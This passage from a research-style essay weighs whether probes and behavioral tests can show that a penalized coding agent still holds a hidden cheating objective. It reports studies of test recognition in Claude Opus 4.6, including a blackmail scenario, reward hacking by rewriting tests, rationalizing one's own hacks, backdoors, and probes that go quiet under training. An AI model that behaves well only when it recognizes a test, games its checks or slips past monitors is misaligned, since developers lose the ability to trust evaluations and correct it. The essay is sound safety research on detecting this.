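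*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of a trusted reference, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and adjusts each score for how much it varies among harmless finetuned models. The top-ranked token, out of 49,152 in most experiments, was often part of the trigger phrase. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it, but this matters less to a developer checking their own training. A bigger limitation is that the coding agent's cue might be a situation, such as a task that nobody seems to be monitoring, rather than a word.

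Steering can also show that a behavior is easy to bring back. *Inoculate or reflect* compared two ways of removing sycophancy. After one of them, a form of inoculation prompting, a short instruction or a single steering direction could bring the sycophancy back. The experimenters also copied activations from the sycophantic model into both corrected models, and sycophancy rose from 0% to 5% in the first and to 3% in the second. It also rose in an untrained control, so they drew no conclusion from this part. Without the control, the small increases would have looked like evidence of a surviving objective.

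### Correlated content

The penalty may have removed the objective while the probe responds to something that usually accompanied it, such as the layout of the exercises. The checks on wording and file names described earlier catch some of these cases. A stricter test changes one feature of an input and keeps the rest fixed.

Luo and colleagues used such a test on artificial grammars. They fitted a probe on sequences that followed only the rules the model was still using. To build each test sequence, they replaced one rule with a deleted one that had the same meaning in the grammar, regenerated the part of the sequence that depended on it, and left every other token unchanged, so the surrounding text could not explain any drop in the probe's accuracy. For the coding agent, the earlier control with solutions to a different exercise serves the same purpose. If the probe scores those solutions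 as highly as the real opportunity, it isn't detecting an available solution.

Correlated content can also come from components that the model uses for other purposes. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work on the Gaperon models, whose developers planted triggers that switch the output to another language. The attention heads that respond to such a trigger largely overlap with those that ordinarily encode the output language. After developers remove the backdoor, those heads should still be active whenever the model writes French, so a probe built on them would respond to French.

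### Natural language autoencoders and test recognition

If the agent behaves well because it recognizes a test, more varied opportunities won't help as long as it recognizes those as tests too. It may do so without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for finding such unspoken recognition. Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

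A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives a single activation *h* and writes a few snippets of text about it. The second, the *reconstructor*, sees only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small, where *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Since only text passes between them, the verbalizer has to write something informative. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

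1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where E denotes an average over many activations and *h̄* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The versions for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. In early experiments without this step, some verbalizers gradually began to produce garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept improving.

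In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. The verbalizer's text for that run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers then measured such signs across 16 evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each, and used another model to look for references to a test. One such reference was enough to count the transcript as test-aware. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives some of the individual rates:

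| Setting | Share with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | Below 1% |

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Steering Opus 4.6 toward a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the measure. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within noise.

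Another experiment comes closer to the situation of a penalized model. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a line of code rewarding even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's text for one token of the prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steered model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when steering with a random direction, so the explanation had captured something that influenced the model's choice. But small changes to the prompt altered the original behavior a good deal, and that behavior did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

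### Doubts about the readings

The measure counts a transcript if any of its 50 explanations mentions a test, which makes it sensitive to rare errors. If each explanation has an independent chance *q* of a false alarm, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰. A false-alarm rate of 0.08% would flag 4% of transcripts, and a rate of 1% would flag 39%. Among 50 internal coding conversations with no test in them, the researchers found two that were flagged, both about designing evaluations, and used this 4% as an approximate noise floor. But two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% is hard to tell from noise, while rates of 16% and 26% are more convincing.

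The measure can also miss cases where the model recognizes a test. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than this suspicion appeared in the explanations. Sampling only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long could explain some of the gap, but the suspicion was missing even from explanations of tokens right next to where the model wrote it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend comparing rates between conditions, and warn against reading a rate of 20% as the model's confidence that it is in a test.

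Individual explanations are often wrong. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that their claims about general topics are accurate about 64% of the time, and their specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. These figures cover claims about the text the model was reading, which people can check. Claims about the model's thoughts may be more or less reliable. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could also infer that a scenario looks like a test even if the original model had not.

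The choice of layer matters too. The researchers gave an auditing agent an autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle of the bias-exploiting version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without any of the training data, the agent found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The output of autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned the individual biases but not the reward models behind them.

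Even an accurate reading would show only that the model recognized the test, and it might have behaved just as well without recognizing it. Testing whether recognition affected the behavior takes an intervention. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research tried this on reasoning models. The rate of covert rule-breaking rose when they removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and fell when they added such remarks. Some of the good behavior in those tests therefore depended on the models thinking they were being tested.

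The coding agent's developer could replace the artificial exercises with copies of real jobs, keep a reachable solution in each, and see whether cheating increases. Steering against test recognition is quicker but needs the same controls as the earlier steering experiments.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the objective persists, in which case the agent would cheat in 0.5% of test runs. If the objective is gone, the agent would never cheat. The developer then observes 300 runs without cheating. If the objective persists, the chance of this is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 0.22. The odds of persistence therefore fall from 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, to 0.43 × 0.22, or about 0.095, which is a probability of about 9%.

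Now suppose a probe is active, and that this happens in 90% of cases where an objective persists and 60% of cases where training has removed it. The active probe multiplies the odds of persistence by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability only to about 12.5%. A more specific probe, active in 90% of persisting cases but only 10% of removed ones, would multiply the odds by 9 and raise the probability to about 46%.

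The false-positive rate therefore matters far more than the probe's response, and it is difficult to measure. Nobody can certify that training has removed an objective from a given model, so the developer has to measure the rate on models that never acquired the objective but received the same penalty. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% would require 29 such models with no false positives, and few studies train that many.

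### Runs with a shared blind spot

The calculation treats every run as an independent chance to see the agent cheat. If all 300 runs lack the necessary cue, or the agent recognizes all of them as tests, they provide no evidence and the probability should stay at 30%. The developer usually doesn't know whether either is true. Suppose the objective persists and there is a 50% chance that none of the runs could have revealed it. The chance of 300 clean runs is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22, or about 0.61.

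| Evidence | Probability of persistence if any run could show cheating | Probability with an even chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 300 clean runs | 9% | 21% |
| 300 clean runs and the active probe | 12.5% | 28% |
| 300 clean runs and the active specific check | 46% | 70% |
| 3,000 clean runs | Below 0.001% | 18% |

With the possible blind spot, further runs can never bring the probability below about 18%. Only a different kind of test can.

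The 70% figure assumes that the specific check works even when the runs fail to reveal the goal. If the missing cue also keeps the representation inactive, the check will respond in those cases no more often than after removal, or 10% of the time, and the probability falls to 39%. Reading the activations on the same prompts as the behavioral test can therefore lose much of the information the second measurement could add.

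A scoring rule can also miss the behavior it is meant to measure. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture* describes a backdoor that makes a model answer every triggered request with "I am sorry. I can not help with that". The usual metric counts only that exact wording. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, subtracting a steering vector seemed to remove 95% of the backdoor's effect, but many of the remaining answers were refusals in slightly different words, which the metric would miss no matter how many runs were scored. With the trigger present, the corrected model gave good answers to 30% of requests, compared with about 66% expected from a model without the backdoor's effect. By that comparison, the method had removed only 46% of the effect.

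### How much caution it warrants

The case for caution is that good behavior proves little when a model might have a reason to behave well. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that without a reliable way to detect deception, developers can't trust evaluations to show what a model is disposed to do. If a model always conceals its goal, its outputs may show no sign of it, and an active representation could be the only warning. The model may also be able to use the surviving representation later, since further training can revive a suppressed behavior.

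One would expect an active representation even after a complete change of behavior. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examined models that had unlearned sensitive information by fitting a new output layer to each of their internal layers. The information was still largely there, but the original output layer had mostly stopped responding to it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning barely changed the first two-thirds of a model's layers. Rupa and Andy report that none of the behavioral erasure methods they applied removed the internal signature of a memorized text. If nearly every corrected model has an active representation, we learn little about a particular model by finding one. Decoding methods also don't show that the model uses the representation, as Barez and colleagues note.

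These results come from facts and texts rather than goals, and Järviniemi notes that at least one unlearning method does defeat linear probes. Still, the results make 60% a more plausible false-positive rate for an ordinary probe than 10%, and at 60% the skeptics are nearly right. The probe's response then justifies running the follow-ups but is weak evidence that the objective persists. The evidence would be stronger if the agent cheated on prompts chosen for their high probe scores, or if it needed much less steering than the reference model to cheat, because either result would suggest that the agent can still act on the representation.

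## Misbehavior with a quiet representation

Suppose instead that the penalized coding agent copies an old solution from the version history in 36 of 300 test runs, and the reference model never does. The probe, which was fitted before the penalty, still stays below its threshold in every run.

### What the behavior settles

The 36 runs show that the agent still takes the grader's solution, which the developer wanted to prevent. By the rule of three, the reference model's rate is below about 1%, so chance can't explain the gap. The developer uses a probe to learn how the agent might behave in untested situations, and a low score doesn't change the fact that it has already misbehaved.

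The cause of the misbehavior is still unknown. The old objective may have survived in a form the probe can't detect, or the penalty may have removed it and something else now leads the agent to the answers. The right fix depends on which is true. If the old objective survived, the agent will probably find further routes to the answers, and the developer should penalize a much wider set of routes. If the penalty runs taught the agent that hidden answers are worth looking for, more of the same penalty could make the misbehavior worse.

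The best behavioral evidence on the cause of the misbehavior is the comparison of four models described earlier, which varies whether a model received the original training and whether it received the penalty. A quiet probe can add to this evidence only if the developer knows why the probe is quiet.

### A two-dimensional example

Fel and colleagues describe three ways a probe can stop detecting a concept during training: the concept's direction can drift, the layer can stop encoding it, or the layer can encode it nonlinearly. A probe can also stop firing when all the activations shift together. Each of these can happen in a space with only two dimensions.

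Suppose each activation is a pair (*x*, *y*), and the original probe labels a run as cheating when *x* is above zero. The last three columns give the AUROC of each probe, counting ties as half:

| Change | Cheating runs | Honest runs | Original probe | Refitted linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift | (−3, 1), (−3, −1) | (−7, 1), (−7, −1) | 1, but no run exceeds the threshold | 1 | 1 |
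| Drift | (1, 2), (−1, 2) | (1, −2), (−1, −2) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonlinear encoding | (2, 2), (−2, −2) | (2, −2), (−2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Erasure | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the shift, moving the threshold to −5 repairs the probe. After the drift, only *y* separates the runs, and it does so perfectly. The direction turns by 90 degrees in this example. A smaller turn does less harm, because the distance between the groups along the probe's original direction is the full distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle. After a turn of 30 degrees, 87% of the distance remains.

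With the nonlinear encoding, both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and no straight line separates them. But the product *xy* is 4 in every cheating run and −4 in every honest one. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and two such units can compute an absolute value. A later layer can therefore compute |*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|, which is also 4 for cheating runs and −4 for honest ones. A linear probe would work on that layer's output. This fits the earlier result that, after a linear erasure, linear probes could read an image's background again within two layers.

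After the concept is erased from these activations, no probe on them can detect it. The agent may still be able to use the concept, since a later layer can retrieve it from the activation of a different token.

### Why a concept moves

A concept can move without any intent to hide it. Fel and colleagues show why in a small linear model. In two dimensions, the activation is (*u*, *c*), where *u* is a feature the model shouldn't use and *c* is one it may use. They set *u* to zero, so the output layer receives (0, *c*).

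If *u* would still help with the task, the model's errors are correlated with it. Each training update then changes the earlier layer in proportion to this correlation. The output layer uses only the second coordinate, so *u* starts to appear there, and the output layer receives (0, *c* + *ku*), with *k* growing from zero. The old copy in the first coordinate doesn't change, because no training signal passes through the deleted direction. In the simulation, the correlation between the unwanted feature and the output layer's input rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

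The same thing happened in their image classifier. When they penalized reliance on the background along one fixed direction, the direction representing the background moved away from it. Recalculating the direction every 50 updates tracked this movement, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%.

Updating the direction is not always enough. In a small nonlinear network, the team refitted the deletion at different intervals. At some intervals, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the unwanted feature, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network was still using the feature, since its accuracy just after a new deletion was about 80%, and it could have reached at most 65.2% without the feature. This was a single run of a toy model, but it shows that even a refitted linear probe can detect very little of a concept while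 the output depends on it.

A successful nonlinear probe doesn't prove that the model depends on the information either. When the researchers removed the layer that could decode the nonlinear form, the information remained, but the model's accuracy fell to 50%.

### Training against harmfulness probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives a direct example of misbehavior with a quiet probe. The researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal behavior they had removed. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored the model's activations on those answers for harmfulness, and training changed the model's weights to lower the scores.

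When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness on 100 test requests stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations of harmful and harmless answers had moved together across the probe's boundary, much like the shift in the table. A new linear probe, fitted after training, separated the two kinds of answers about as well as a probe fitted to the original models, with AUROCs of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama.

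Harmfulness fell when the researchers kept updating the probe during training. New linear probes still reached 0.87 and 0.90, so they conclude that developers can monitor the model after such training. The figures are for the best layer in each model, so they slightly overstate how well the probes work.

Fel and colleagues ran the same kind of training and also measured how well the original probe still worked. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used in training was fixed or updated. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it reached 0.30 after 400 updates, which means the probe ranked a harmful answer below a harmless one 70% of the time. Refitted linear probes recovered AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, and the gain was about the same in a model trained without a harmfulness penalty, so there was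 little sign of nonlinear encoding.

The two papers agree about refitted probes but describe the old probe's failure differently. A pure shift in activations can't lower AUROC, because it leaves the ranking of examples unchanged. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* shows the shift most clearly over the first five updates, so the activations may have shifted early and been rearranged later.

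Training used only the probe at layer 19, but the original probes for other layers also lost accuracy, from about the sixth layer on. The training signal for layer 19 passes back through the earlier layers and changes them too. Using an old probe at another layer would therefore not have solved the problem.

Activations also grew during this training, and some passed a limit beyond which the training procedure ignored them. A low average score might then simply mean that the activations had left the range in which the probe applied.

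In both papers, training could change the activations that the probe read. To test whether this caused the failure, Fel and colleagues started with a harmfulness penalty that reached the model only through its choice of words, then added a probe penalty on the activations. Adding this penalty cut the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. When the probe's score served only as a reward for the text, AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. They ran each setting only once.

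Rewards also reduced harmfulness more than training through the probe did. The best reward method brought it down to 0.01 on both models, compared with 0.16 and 0.19. But the models also refused 14–20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, instead of 2–10%. With much longer training, the answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals that still received good scores.

A refitted probe that works again needs the same scrutiny as the original. In one example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the trained Llama model reinterpreted a request and answered with a harmless dessert recipe, but a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in that recipe.

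### Training that leaves probes valid

Most training does not directly optimize a probe's score, and probes often still work after it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes to four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by a stronger model.

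The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on types of prompt left out of the fit, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on 2,474 prompts from other sources. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation between the two groups, more than the 82–86% predicted by the cosine rule from the two-dimensional example.

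In the reasoning models, 38 directions unrelated to safety had turned by similar amounts. A developer who finds that the "answer key" direction has turned by 30 degrees should therefore check how far unrelated directions have turned before attributing the change to the penalty.

Part of this stability may come from the prompts' wording. The probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they partly detected alarming language, which any of these models would probably still recognize.

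Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found even less movement under reinforcement learning. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on LeetCode programming problems and let them edit the function that tested their solutions. Both learned to rewrite the tests. The directions for taking shortcuts, deceiving and being aware of an evaluation had cosines of at least 0.99 with their original versions, so they had turned by at most about 8 degrees. In the Countdown models, as in the harmfulness experiment, the original probe kept working much better when its score affected only the reward.

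If the coding agent's penalty only subtracted points for opening a file, drift is therefore less likely to explain the quiet probe than if training had adjusted the activations directly. Drift is still worth checking for, because none of these studies penalized an established objective and then found the model still pursuing it by a new route.

### Probes aimed at the wrong concept

A valid probe can be quiet because the agent's behavior doesn't involve what the probe measures. A developer might use a deception probe to look for cheating because people often describe cheating as deceptive.

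Wu and Tang tested this choice. For each of their three concepts, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In one shortcut pair, one sentence described closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other described solving the underlying problems. They used 60 pairs to find each concept's direction and the other 20 to check it. All three directions classified every check pair correctly.

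When the models began rewriting tests, scores along the shortcut direction rose with the cheating and separated cheating runs from others with an AUROC of 0.97. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. Deception scores rose slightly, but the scores of cheating and honest runs overlapped a good deal. Evaluation-awareness scores rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama.

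A developer with only the deception probe might have seen little internal sign that a model was rewriting its tests. The developer could not have predicted this from the probe's perfect score on the check pairs, which shows only that the direction distinguishes sentences about deception. Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent this cheating mainly as an opportunistic shortcut.

Even a probe for the right general concept may be fitted to the wrong examples. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a probe fitted on models instructed to deceive scored 0.99 on similar examples but only 0.73 on the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. This gap was present before any training against probes.

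A model can also recognize an act as cheating in general but describe it differently when the act is its own. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B multiple-choice questions about tricks such as manipulating a program's exit code. The model identified these as reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task) both before and after reinforcement learning. When the questions were about the model itself, it more often chose answers that described the trick as preventing a problem, and training strengthened this tendency. The researchers interpret this as rationalization rather than lost knowledge. They didn't measure activations, but a probe fitted on factual statements about cheating could similarly miss the model's own cheating.

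*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues more generally that probes for internal conflict can miss a model that treats its harmful act as good.

### When the model's assessment changes

A probe that works as intended can also give a lower score because the model's assessment of the same act has changed. Suppose a probe distinguishes actions the agent treats as forbidden from those it treats as allowed. If the agent comes to treat copying from the version history as allowed, the score for copying will fall even though neither the probe nor the encoding has changed.

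A model's representation of truth can change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They then gave the model a conversation in which an AI talked about its own consciousness. By the end, the probe's true and false labels for answers about consciousness had swapped. Answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, kept their labels. The model's weights never changed, and the effect appeared even when another model had written the conversation.

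The researchers summarized the change with a margin. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the true and false answers, the margin is

Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)],

summed over the questions. It is positive when the probe tends to score true answers higher and negative when the order reverses.

The general questions acted as a control. If the encoding of truth had drifted, the margin should have fallen for those too. Because it changed only for questions about the conversation's topic, the better explanation is that the model's assessment had changed.

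A simpler trick, telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving examples of reversed answers, made the margin negative for the control questions on basic science as well. The researchers suspected that the probe had been detecting which answer was expected rather than which was true. When they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, the new probe could handle this prompt, but its scores still reversed in the conversation about consciousness.

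For the coding agent, the controls would be actions that are clearly forbidden, such as deleting a customer's files, or clearly allowed, such as reading the exercise instructions. The developer would place them in the same kind of session as the copying. If the probe still classifies the controls correctly, a low score for copying suggests that the agent represents copying differently. This might be reasonable, for example if an earlier message said that the repository includes worked solutions for reference. Or the penalty might have caused the change by marking only one file as forbidden. In either case the probe works, and the developer still needs to correct the copying if it is unwanted.

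### A different cause

The quiet probe may also be right. The original objective may be gone, and the agent may copy solutions for some other reason.

Current rewards can bring cheating back after a period without it, as happened with Wu and Tang's models. In roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their solutions failed the rewritten tests too. They then went back to solving the problems honestly. After about 25 steps, they began editing the tests again, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed. This happened in all five training runs of each model.

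The return of cheating depended on how much reward the models earned for honest work. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never resumed cheating, but Llama did resume. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, cheating returned sooner. The models' early tendency to edit tests may have helped cheating return, but the cheating that came back used a different method, and its own rewards sustained it. If the coding agent was trained further after being penalized, the developer should therefore check whether that training rewarded copying before concluding that the old objective survived.

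A *positive control* helps distinguish a broken probe from a working one. The developer instructs the penalized agent to retrieve the old solution and checks whether the probe responds. If it doesn't, the developer can conclude little from its lack of response in the other 36 runs. If it does, the lack of response in those runs is better evidence that they have a different cause. However, an agent may represent following an instruction differently from seeking the answers unprompted.

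Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the old objective caused the copying (all numbers here are invented). If the cause were new, the original probe would be quiet 90% of the time. If the cause were the old objective, the probe would still be quiet 50% of the time, because training may have broken it. A quiet probe then lowers the probability that the old objective was the cause only to about 56%. If a successful positive control reduces the 50% to 10%, a quiet probe lowers that probability to about 21%. The agent copies in 12% of runs in both cases.

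### Checking a quiet measurement

The developer should reserve at least one probe for evaluation and never use its score in training, whether as a loss or reward, to filter the training data, or to choose between checkpoints. Each of these uses favors models that score low on the probe, and some will score low for the wrong reason. The evaluation probe should be fitted to different examples from any probe used in training, since two probes fitted to the same data would probably fail together. Keeping the probe separate doesn't guarantee that it will stay reliable, because the harmfulness training damaged even probes at layers that the training never used.

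The developer should next refit the probe on new labeled cases. This is easier than when the agent behaves well, because the agent now produces positive examples. Thirty-six examples are too few for a probe with thousands of weights, but at a rate of 12%, another 2,500 runs would yield about 300 more. The negative examples should be honest runs on the same tasks, with some tasks held out for testing. The developer should also run the reference model on the same text and fit a probe to its activations. If that probe does equally well, both probes may be detecting only that someone is copying a solution.

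The developer should repeat this at several layers and at several points before the agent issues the command, since the agent may decide to copy while planning, long before the token where the original probe was applied. If linear probes fail at every layer and position tested, a nonlinear probe is worth trying, with random labels as a control. The best layer and position then need to be confirmed on fresh runs. It also helps to check whether the activations are much larger or smaller than before the penalty, because a probe's scores mean little far outside the range it was fitted on.

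Finally, the developer should repeat the model diff with a new crosscoder on text that includes the new misbehavior, because the earlier diff may have used runs in which the agent never copied anything. The developer could then ablate the new diff's candidates during the tests to see whether any contributes to the copying.

If one does, the checkpoint from before the penalty can help identify the cause. If the latent was active in that checkpoint when the agent opened answers.txt, and ablating it there reduces the cheating, that would link the new behavior to the old objective. If the latent appears only after the penalty, and also appears in a model that received the penalty without learning to seek answers, the penalty more likely created it.
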